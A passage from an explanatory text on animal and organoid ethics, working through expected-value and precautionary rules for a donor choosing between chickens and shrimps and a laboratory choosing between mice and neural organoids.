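A donor has to choose between beneficiaries, so the expected-value rule fits better, with a low threshold to exclude the remotest possibilities. Suppose her gift could relieve the same relative amount of suffering for either 2,000 chickens or 20,000 shrimps. Rethink Priorities' average figures, which already include the chance of sentience, are about 0.33 for a chicken and 0.19 for a shrimp. The totals are:

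- the chickens: 2,000 × 0.33 = 660
- the shrimps: 20,000 × 0.19 = 3,800

She should help the shrimps. If she used the median of 0.029 for a shrimp, their total would be only 580 and she would help the chickens, so the choice depends heavily on a small chance that shrimps can feel a great deal. If she wants to avoid the risk of making no difference, she might reasonably choose the chickens, provided she takes the same attitude to risk in the rest of her giving.

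Someone choosing between charities would misuse the rule if they multiplied by the chance of sentience twice, tried several sets of estimates and reported only the one that favoured their preferred charity, or chose their attitude to risk after seeing the totals. A fundraiser would misuse it by inventing a benefit large enough to outweigh any doubt about whether a being is sentient.

### Experiments on brain tissue

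Say a laboratory can test a drug on either 40 mice or 1,000 neural organoids. Its scientists give each mouse a 95% chance of being sentient and a welfare capacity of 0.2. They give each organoid a 2% chance and a capacity of 0.05. Assume the experiment would cause the same relative harm to any sentient subject.

| | 40 mice | 1,000 organoids |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary rule | 8 | 50 |
| Expected-value rule | 7.6 | 1 |

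If the laboratory treated every candidate as certainly sentient, it would experiment on the mice, which almost certainly feel pain, to spare tissue that probably feels nothing. It should use the organoids. Shriver's division of labour fits this decision well. The laboratory would use expected value to choose between the subjects and precaution to set basic protections for the ones it chooses. It could, for instance, avoid growing brain structures that the experiment doesn't need.

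The choice depends on the estimate that the organoids have a 2% chance of being sentient. At the same welfare capacity, they would outweigh the mice if that chance rose above about 15%. Under Birch's proposals, an organoid with a working brainstem would be a sentience candidate, and further research on it would need ethical review. The laboratory should therefore decide before it starts which findings would make it stop and reconsider.

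Researchers who want to go ahead have a reason to keep the estimated probability of sentience low, so outside experts should set it and explain their reasons, as Dung proposes for AI systems. A laboratory would misuse the expected-value rule if it treated an unknown probability as zero, or avoided a test because the result might raise the estimate.
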